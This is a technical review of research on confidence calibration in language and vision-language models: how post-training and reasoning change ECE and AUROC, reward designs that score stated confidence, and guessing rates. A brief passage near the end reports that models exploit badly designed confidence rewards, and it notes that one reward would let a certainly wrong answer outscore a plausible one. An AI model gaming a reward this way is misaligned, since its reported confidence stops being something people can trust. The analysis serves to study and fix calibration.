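*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines how each stage of post-training affects calibration in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. It measures calibration on next-token prediction, on the first token of names in Wikipedia text, and on MMLU. Instruction tuning worsened calibration, especially with machine-written training data, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then left it roughly unchanged. Tuning only a small set of parameters reduced the decline.

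Tao, Dong and colleagues describe their own finding as consistent with this study, but on instruction tuning the two point in opposite directions.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) tested 15 chat models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*. Token probabilities were consistently miscalibrated, but in models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. More accurate models separated right answers from wrong ones better but did not have lower calibration error. Post-training can therefore distort a model's confidence levels while leaving much of their ranking intact.

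### Three versions of Mistral-7B

The most direct test of post-training in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three models from one lineage:

- Mistral-7B, which is pretrained-only.
- A version with supervised training on instructions and example responses.
- A version with the same supervised training followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

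The researchers sampled full-sentence answers and grouped them by meaning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

This fits the theory that a model becomes calibrated by minimising a proper loss. Supervised instruction tuning uses log loss, like pretraining. DPO's loss instead falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. If the preferred response says Canberra and the rejected one says Sydney, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their probabilities widens, whether or not the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

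The comparison covers only one lineage, and the DPO version also had the most training. Its result also differs from that of Zhu and colleagues, who found that supervised instruction tuning was the stage that harmed calibration. The training data may be one reason for the difference. A proper loss favors calibration on the data it is applied to, and calibration on a small set of similar machine-written responses may not carry over to exam questions.

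### Separating post-training from the chat format

Assistants usually receive questions in a chat format, which pretrained-only models do not need. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) therefore tested six post-trained models on MMLU with and without the chat format. They used the probabilities of the answer letters, without step-by-step reasoning.

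Post-training raised ECE by 13.1 points on average and accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE and 1.1 points to accuracy. The table compares the pretrained-only models with the post-trained ones in chat format. Each cell lists the smaller model first.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | ECE, pretrained-only | ECE, post-trained | Error rate, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
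| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 6.6, 5.7 | 16.7, 10.9 | 30.9, 20.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4, 30 | 4.3, 4.0 | 24.2, 13.7 | 27.0, 16.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 27 | 6.2, 10.3 | 42.1, 24.5 | 41.9, 25.5 |

In every family, post-training raised ECE less for the larger model, mostly because the larger model makes fewer errors. Post-trained ECE is about half the error rate for both Llama models, 80% to 90% of the error rate for both Qwen models, and nearly equal to it for both Gemma models, so the larger models' confidence is not much more realistic than the smaller ones'.

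The paper describes an ECE over all four options, but these figures fit the usual ECE for the top answer. The smaller Gemma's ECE is about equal to its error rate, whereas over all four options even a fully confident model's ECE would be only half its error rate. Most of the accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test set of only 285 questions. Even with a test set that small, increases of 10 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance.

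Stated confidence also became less well calibrated after post-training. The ECE of Qwen3-4B's stated confidence rose from 45.4 to 65.4 points, in a test that asked the model to rate each of four options in turn. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that gives every option 90% has an ECE of 65 points. The result reflects a failure to reject wrong answers, so it doesn't contradict studies in which a model rates only the answer it chose.

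Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier response than when the user supplied it. Stated confidence differed by an average of 18 percentage points, and by 11 points for GPT-5.2. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered calibration error without retraining.

Overconfidence can be hard to correct when many answers have the same extreme confidence. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini's uncorrected confidence was 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o's on 22.7%. A correction that uses only the confidence value can lower all of these confidences together, but it cannot separate the answers that are more likely to be wrong from the rest.

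### Why reasoning can make a model look underconfident

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, pretrained-only models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on mathematics problems. This underconfidence comes partly from scoring only the most frequent sampled answer.

Suppose a model gets a problem wrong in 40% of its attempts, with the errors spread over many different answers. In 50 attempts, about 30 give the right answer, and no wrong answer appears nearly as often. The most frequent answer is therefore almost always right, but its confidence is only about 60%. Over many such problems, the model would be nearly 100% accurate and underconfident by about 40 points, because accuracy is measured on the most frequent of 50 answers while confidence reflects how often a single attempt succeeds.

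When a model answers immediately, disagreement among its samples more often reflects a lack of knowledge. If it lacks the knowledge to tell whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, drawing more samples won't establish which is correct.

The theory of loss optimality allows for poor calibration after reasoning but does not predict whether models will be overconfident or underconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the easier GSM8K problems and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 ones.

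### What changes between versions of Qwen3

Tao, Dong and colleagues compared pretrained-only Qwen3 models with post-trained versions, which they ran normally and in a mode with longer reasoning. They conclude that post-training lowers ECE with all three of their confidence measures, but their full results do not support this for token probability. Each cell below gives results for the pretrained-only model, the post-trained model and its reasoning mode, in that order. Figures are in percent or percentage points.

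| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated number | ECE, hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27.5, 24.8, 41.5 | 54.6, 57.9, 37.5 | 71.1, 66.3, 55.6 | 32.1, 35.6, 38.9 |
| 1.7 | 37.4, 39.9, 69.5 | 43.5, 53.9, 22.4 | 53.9, 49.9, 24.9 | 33.4, 33.7, 22.1 |
| 4 | 52.6, 52.9, 76.6 | 32.4, 41.8, 14.2 | 40.3, 37.0, 16.5 | 32.9, 32.8, 14.4 |
| 8 | 55.6, 58.7, 84.0 | 31.0, 36.3, 7.2 | 35.9, 32.0, 7.3 | 30.7, 29.9, 6.8 |
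| 14 | 59.3, 63.2, 82.9 | 27.0, 29.2, 9.0 | 33.5, 26.6, 9.6 | 28.4, 24.7, 8.4 |
| 30 (mixture-of-experts) | 60.4, 66.2, 86.1 | 25.3, 26.9, 8.0 | 32.4, 26.4, 6.8 | 26.9, 24.3, 5.2 |

At all six sizes, ordinary post-training raised the ECE of token probability by 2 to 10 points and lowered the ECE of stated numerical confidence by 3 to 7 points. The ECE of hedging words fell clearly only in the two largest models.

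Some of the fall in stated-number ECE comes from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this gives an average confidence of 91.5% before post-training and 90.7% after, so the 3.1-point rise in accuracy accounts for most of the 3.9-point fall in ECE. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed, so its stated confidence must have fallen.

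The same calculation gives 91.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model in reasoning mode. Its stated confidence is almost the same as in normal mode, but its accuracy is 25 points higher and its ECE is 25 points lower. This weakens the paper's claim that reasoning improves confidence estimates without needing higher accuracy.

AUROC gives better evidence of a real improvement. The AUROC of the 8-billion-parameter model's stated confidence rose from 0.660 to 0.712 with post-training and to 0.764 in reasoning mode. The AUROC of its token probability hardly changed with post-training (0.565 to 0.572) but rose to 0.785 in reasoning mode.

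The excluded responses, 17% on average, make these gains less certain. Reasoning models often reached the length limit before answering. If this happened mostly on hard questions, dropping those responses would make the reasoning mode look more accurate and better calibrated than it is.

### How much of the conflict the designs explain

The two studies differ in almost every part of the measurement:

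| | *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* | Tao, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Share of 50 samples with the same meaning | Average token probability, stated number or hedging words in one response |
| Prompt | Five solved examples; answer as a phrase, a sentence or after reasoning | No solved examples; short reasoning before every answer |
| Questions | Open questions on mathematics and facts | Multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro |
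| Calibration metric | SmoothECE | ECE with ten bins |

The prompt probably matters a lot. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also includes results for Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2. The table gives calibration error before and after post-training.

| Parameters (billions) | Answer in a sentence | Answer after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7, 49.0 | 23.0, 9.9 |
| 8 | 3.1, 50.7 | 20.3, 12.6 |
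| 14 | 2.4, 50.4 | 20.2, 15.4 |

Post-training greatly raised calibration error when the models answered in a sentence but lowered it when they reasoned first. Both results make sense if post-training raises confidence. The pretrained-only models were nearly calibrated when they answered in a sentence, so higher confidence would make them overconfident. They were generally underconfident when they reasoned first, so some increase in confidence would reduce the error.

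(The error for phrase answers was 94 to 95 points after post-training. That is possible only if about 6% or fewer of the answers counted as correct. The researchers excluded phrase answers that were too long, so this figure may reflect a formatting problem.)

Most of the conflict therefore disappears when the comparisons are more alike. When models answer without reasoning, calibration is worse after post-training, whether measured from sampled answers or letter probabilities. Both studies find some improvement for answers given after reasoning. However, the calibration of token probability got worse in Tao, Dong and colleagues' results, so their study supports a benefit mainly for stated confidence.

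The designs don't show how much each difference contributes. Tao, Dong and colleagues measured agreement among ten samples, but only for post-trained models. By this measure, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 25 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 32 for its stated confidence and 36 for token probability. Applying the same three measures to the pretrained-only model, with and without reasoning, would allow a direct comparison.

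Further training can also restore calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a post-trained Qwen3-4B and trained it in three ways on the same data from seven tasks. Supervised training lowered its average ECE to 3.4 points, with an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning and DPO narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy, and their AUROCs were 0.809 and 0.785. The training data covered the test tasks, so the result may not hold for tasks the model wasn't trained on.

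### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for either answer is the same whether the model states 51% or 100% confidence, so training does not reward the model for reporting its uncertainty accurately.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence:

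$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so accurate confidence gives the highest reward for any given answer. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36, and stating 100% earns 0.20.

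The reward for correctness is necessary because, with only the squared-error penalty, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would lose 0.24 on average. Replacing the squared error with log loss brings the problem back, because the log penalty can outweigh the reward for being right.

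Damani and colleagues started with a pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Version | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
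| Pretrained-only | 39.7 | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0 | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1 | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the correctness-only reward has an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence for almost every answer. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 53 to 37 only because accuracy rose. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE got worse.

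The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it gave an ECE of 10 points, compared with 26 for the correctness-only reward. Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty was not the main source of the gain. Adding that instruction to the correctness-only model lowered its HotpotQA error only from 37 to 34 points, while the model trained with the combined reward had an error of 9 points without the instruction.

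An ECE of 21 points on unfamiliar datasets is still high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among options, subtracts the probability of the chosen option from the usual reward. On average, this is equivalent to minimising the Brier score. In three training runs, SanSi's ECE was 9.3, 7.1 and 6.4 points, compared with 9.9, 10.0 and 7.9 for supervised training, and accuracy was similar.

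*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets. The balance between the two parts of the reward therefore matters in practice.

### How often current models guess

Most tests of leading models in late 2026 report whether a model guesses rather than how well calibrated it is. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. The rest are mostly questions the model declines to answer.

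Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model can guess often and still be calibrated. Suppose it answers 500 of 1,000 questions with 100% confidence and gets them all right. It guesses on the other 500 with 20% confidence and gets 20% of them right. Its ECE is zero, but its guessing rate is 100% because it answers every question.

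Another model might answer only 600 of the 1,000 questions, always state 100% confidence and get 540 right. It guesses on 60 of the 460 questions it doesn't answer correctly, a rate of 13%, but it is overconfident by 10 points on the answers it gives, because only 90% of them are right.

The rate therefore depends heavily on how sure a model has to be before it answers. Training can lower that threshold. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

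The published rates are also not a controlled comparison between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort, a setting for how much a model reasons, while Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort. More reasoning could help a model notice that it doesn't know an answer, or lead it to a plausible wrong one. Each model's rate also covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the questions differ between models. To measure calibration, the firm would also need a confidence for each answer.

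## Vision-language models that answer in text

A generative vision-language model writes its answer, so it can describe a photograph or solve a geometry problem from a diagram, whereas CLIP can only choose among class names that a user supplies. An image encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and a small network converts these into the same form as the language model's token embeddings. The language model then processes the image and question together and writes a reply token by token. As with text-only models, token probability, agreement among sampled answers and the model's stated confidence can all serve as measures of confidence.

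A vision-language model can misread an image or reason incorrectly about what it has read. Suppose a bar chart shows sales rising from 40 to 60, and the model is asked for the percentage increase, which is 50%. A model that misreads the second bar as 80 will answer 100%, even if its arithmetic is correct. A model that reads both bars correctly but divides by 60 will answer 33%. If a model reads such charts correctly 80% of the time and, when it does, reasons correctly 90% of the time, its confidence should be 72%. Confidence based only on the reasoning would be 90%, which is 18 points too high.

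### The same problem as a picture and as text

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the first kind of error by giving models the same problem in two forms, such as a function drawn as a graph or written as a formula. The models reasoned step by step and then stated a confidence. On the mathematics problems, the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 0.8 points with formulas and 35.3 with graphs. For OpenAI's o1, it was 0.7 with formulas and 18.7 with graphs.

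Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved only 60.3% of the problems from graphs. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence was about 96%. Its confidence evidently didn't reflect how hard it is to read a graph.

*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion from three models and three datasets. Adding pictures lowered both accuracy and confidence, and the models identified the limits of their knowledge better than their text-only counterparts did. Xuan and colleagues tested misreading more directly by changing only the form of the problem, whereas this study compares different models.

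### Stated confidence by model family

Most of the models Xuan and colleagues tested were badly overconfident. The table shows results on MMMU-Pro, which has exam-style questions with pictures and ten answer options, and MathVision, which has problems from mathematics competitions.

| Model | Accuracy, MMMU-Pro | ECE, MMMU-Pro | AUROC, MMMU-Pro | ECE, MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 | 4.7 | 0.800 | 11.1 |
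| o4-mini | 68.7 | 17.4 | 0.790 | 32.7 |
| o1 | 70.4 | 24.5 | 0.700 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 32.1 | 0.689 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-R1V2-38B | 55.2 | 31.2 | 0.705 | 42.7 |
| InternVL3-78B | 55.1 | 38.7 | 0.634 | 61.7 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 45.2 | 43.3 | 0.638 | 59.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 49.2 | 0.560 | 61.2 |

On MMMU-Pro, o3 and o1 differ by 3 points in accuracy but by 20 points in ECE, so accuracy can't explain the difference in calibration. The AUROC of o3 is also higher. Xuan and colleagues attribute o3's advantage to its ability to use images within its reasoning, which o4-mini shares. But these are the only two models in the study with this ability, both come from OpenAI, and the company has not published how it trained them. Even o4-mini had an ECE of 38.8 points on MathVista, another mathematics test.

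### Token probability against stated confidence

In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of confidence on multiple-choice questions. They computed token probability by rescaling the probabilities of the option labels to sum to one, and got stated confidence by asking the model to give each option a percentage. The table gives ECE for token probability, then for stated confidence.

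| Model | MMBench (general) | MMStar (harder) | ConBench (consistency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 5.1, 7.5 | 17.1, 26.9 | 14.1, 11.0 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 5.1, 11.0 | 18.7, 27.0 | 12.3, 13.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.6, 9.4 | 20.1, 20.4 | 16.0, 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.4, 37.6 | 12.3, 29.3 | 9.3, 38.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 9.2, 12.2 | 24.6, 46.6 | 10.6, 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6, 6.0 | 28.4, 21.7 | 12.3, 8.4 |
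| GPT-4o-mini | 13.4, 8.1 | 43.7, 19.1 | 19.7, 14.1 |

Token probability had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 13 of 15 cases for the open models, but a higher ECE in all six cases for the two OpenAI models. Token probability had the higher AUROC in all 21 cases, so it separated right answers from wrong ones better even where it was less well calibrated.

Some of the paper's other figures need checking. Its precision-recall scores, which depend on accuracy, imply that GPT-4o answered about 21% of the diagram questions in AI2D correctly, but a separate table gives 68%. The reported ECE of 54.9 points for GPT-4o's token probability on AI2D is therefore weak evidence that calibration is especially hard on diagrams. The same calculation gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B an accuracy of 88% on MMBench, but the table gives 59%, so the model's very high ECE for stated confidence is also doubtful.

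Dang and colleagues combined the two kinds of confidence, and the agreement between them, in a small statistical model fitted on labelled examples. On MMStar, this lowered GPT-4o's ECE to 7.7 points, but the combined score's AUROC was slightly below that of token probability alone. They mainly compare this corrected score with uncorrected ones. Correcting token probability alone with the same labels would show how much the combination adds.

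Token probability also depends on the form of the answer. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave short answers to 2,000 questions about photographs. Its average confidence was 99.9% but its accuracy was 55.6%, an ECE of 44.3 points. Every prediction fell in the top confidence bin, so no practical threshold could separate the errors from the correct answers. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that confidence can change greatly while the answer stays identical.

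### What reasoning does to token probability

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested how well several kinds of confidence rank answers when a model reasons first. They used the prediction rejection ratio, on which 0 is no better than chance. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista:

| Version | Accuracy | Ranking by answer-token probability | Ranking by agreement among ten samples |
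|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 63.6 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

Welch and colleagues propose, as an explanation, that the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model states it. If the reasoning ends with "so the object is 3 inches long", the token "3" is almost certain to follow, whether or not that length is correct. The token's probability then measures its agreement with the preceding text.

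Researchers masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning for 3,900 questions and recomputed the answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answers were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the mentions themselves cause much of the drop in ranking score when models reason before answering.

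Tao, Dong and colleagues found the opposite for text-only Qwen3-8B, whose token probability separated right and wrong answers better in reasoning mode. They averaged over the whole response, while Welch and colleagues used only the answer tokens. Low-probability tokens earlier in the response can therefore affect only Tao, Dong and colleagues' measure.

Agreement among samples avoids the problem because separate attempts can reach different answers. But agreement doesn't always work better with reasoning. On a test of recognising pet breeds, reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, and the ranking score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

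### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

To separate the two sources of error, Xuan and colleagues had a model first describe the picture and rate its confidence in the description, then answer the question given that rating. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, this lowered ECE on the picture problems from 43.1 to 36.5 points. About half of the reduction came from higher accuracy.

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train the separation into the model by reinforcement learning. The model describes the image, reasons from the description, answers, and then gives a visual confidence $v$ and a reasoning confidence $r$, each from 0 to 10 and rescaled to between 0 and 1. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

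$$q = \frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

The harmonic mean of $v$ and $r$ stays close to the smaller of the two. With $v = 0.2$ and $r = 0.9$, it is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55.

Training $q$ is straightforward, because the correct answers are available. Training $v$ is harder, since nobody has labelled which descriptions are right. The researchers estimate visual certainty by hiding a random 80% of the image patches and measuring how much the model's predictions for the description change:

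$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_t(w)\,\log\frac{p_t(w)}{p'_t(w)}$$

Here $p_t(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ at position $t$ with the full image, and $p'_t(w)$ is its probability with the masked one. If the model would write "red" just as readily with most of the picture hidden, $D$ is near zero, and the word probably came from habits of language. A model can also depend on the image and still be torn between two readings, so the score subtracts the log of the average entropy $H$ of the predictions:

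$$S = \log D - \log H$$

Suppose the model gives 90% to "red" and 10% to "blue" with the full image, and 50% to each with the masked image. Then $D$ is 0.37, $H$ is 0.33 and $S$ is 0.12. If the masked image also gave 90% and 10%, $D$ would be zero and $S$ extremely low.

After rescaling $S$ to a value $\tilde S$ between 0 and 1, the reward for an attempt is

$$R = y - 2(q-y)^2 - 0.4(v-\tilde S)^2$$

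with $y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. One further step adjusts the penalty on attempts that do worse than the model's other attempts at the same question. It is up to 10% larger for words in the description with low visual certainty and up to 10% smaller for words with high certainty.

The design has two theoretical weaknesses. First, the rescaling compares each description with others in the same training batch, so the targets for $v$ average about 0.5 even if every description is right. This makes $v$ a relative score rather than a probability. Second, the double weight on the confidence penalty means a certainly wrong answer can earn more than one that might be right, which Damani and colleagues' reward prevents. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, stated with 40% confidence, earns −0.08 on average before the visual term, while a certainly wrong answer stated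 with 0% confidence earns 0. Accuracy still rose in training, so the models don't seem to have exploited this much.

### Results of VL-Calibration

Xiao, Xu and Gan trained on 12,000 problems and tested on thirteen benchmarks of mathematics, logic, counting and general knowledge. Each cell gives average accuracy, ECE and AUROC. The middle column shows the strongest earlier method, Damani and colleagues' reward with a single confidence.

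| Model | Before training | Single confidence | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.6, 42.1, 0.524 | 70.4, 16.7, 0.694 | 72.7, 9.8, 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.0, 40.1, 0.553 | 73.1, 17.1, 0.670 | 76.1, 7.1, 0.764 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65.2, 38.8, 0.569 | – | 80.3, 8.2, 0.767 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | – | 65.6, 20.9, 0.649 | 68.9, 10.3, 0.701 |

The comparison with the single confidence is the more reliable one. The paper describes the untrained models as severely overconfident, but the 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 33.2 points on a counting test where it was wrong only 9% of the time. Overconfidence can account for at most 9 of those points. The rest must be underconfidence, or responses whose confidence the scoring program failed to extract. (The untrained 30-billion-parameter model's confidence is the probability it gave to its answer being true, so that row mixes two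 measures.)

In the 4-billion-parameter model, asking for two scores lowered ECE only from 16.7 to 16.4 points by itself. Adding the visual certainty target lowered it to 12.1, and the adjusted penalties lowered it to 9.8. ECE also varied with the amount of masking, from 18.8 points with 20% of the image hidden to 14.2 with all of it hidden.

The most direct test of visual confidence removed the images from a set of mathematics problems. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model's average confidence fell only from 93% to 70%. After training with the single-confidence reward, it fell from 94% to 53%, and after training with VL-Calibration, from 83% to 22%. Calibration on harder material remains a problem, with ECE on MMMU-Pro still at 33.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 22.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

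### Larger and smaller versions

Xuan and colleagues tested two generations of Qwen models at 7 and 72 billion parameters, which gives the clearest comparisons within a model family. Each cell lists the smaller model first, and confidence is the number the model stated.

| Family and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, MMMU-Pro | 32.7, 48.5 | 59.4, 41.1 | 0.534, 0.636 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MMMU-Pro | 38.7, 53.8 | 49.6, 39.2 | 0.593, 0.658 |
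| Qwen2-VL, Visual SimpleQA | 25.8, 45.4 | 60.3, 27.2 | 0.567, 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Visual SimpleQA | 32.2, 49.6 | 25.2, 37.1 | 0.785, 0.564 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MathVista | 45.5, 49.9 | 41.8, 46.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MathVision | 24.9, 40.8 | 66.0, 58.0 | – |

On MMMU-Pro, as in text-only models that state their confidence, ECE falls with size mainly because accuracy rises, and AUROC improves modestly. Assuming the models were overconfident in every bin, average confidence fell with size from 92% to 90% in Qwen2-VL and rose from 88% to 93% in Qwen2.5-VL. On MathVista, the larger Qwen2.5-VL was 4 points more accurate than the smaller one but about 9 points more confident, so its calibration was worse.

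Visual SimpleQA, a set of factual questions about pictures, gives opposite results for the two generations. ECE on this test covers only the questions a model attempted. The small Qwen2.5-VL may have declined the questions that were hardest for it, which would make it look better calibrated.

Size also seems to improve calibration less with pictures than with text. On problems available in both forms, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters lowered Qwen2.5-VL's ECE by 8.4 points for text but only 3.6 for pictures. Most of the parameters in these models belong to the language model, so increasing size may improve reasoning much more than visual perception.

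After training with VL-Calibration, larger models no longer give better confidence estimates. AUROC is nearly identical at 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, although accuracy rises by almost 8 points, and ECE shows no steady trend. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, so it is the smallest of the three by active parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model was tested five times, but this does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

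There is too little evidence to tell whether size matters for token probability or agreement among samples. GPT-4o had a lower ECE for token probability than GPT-4o-mini on all three tests in the earlier table, but it was also more accurate, and OpenAI has not published the size of either. Among four models of 2 to 12 billion parameters that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested, the largest did not rank its answers better than the smallest, but each came from a different family. Testing one family of vision-language models in several sizes, like the six of text-only Qwen3, in all three ways on the same pictures would be much more informative.
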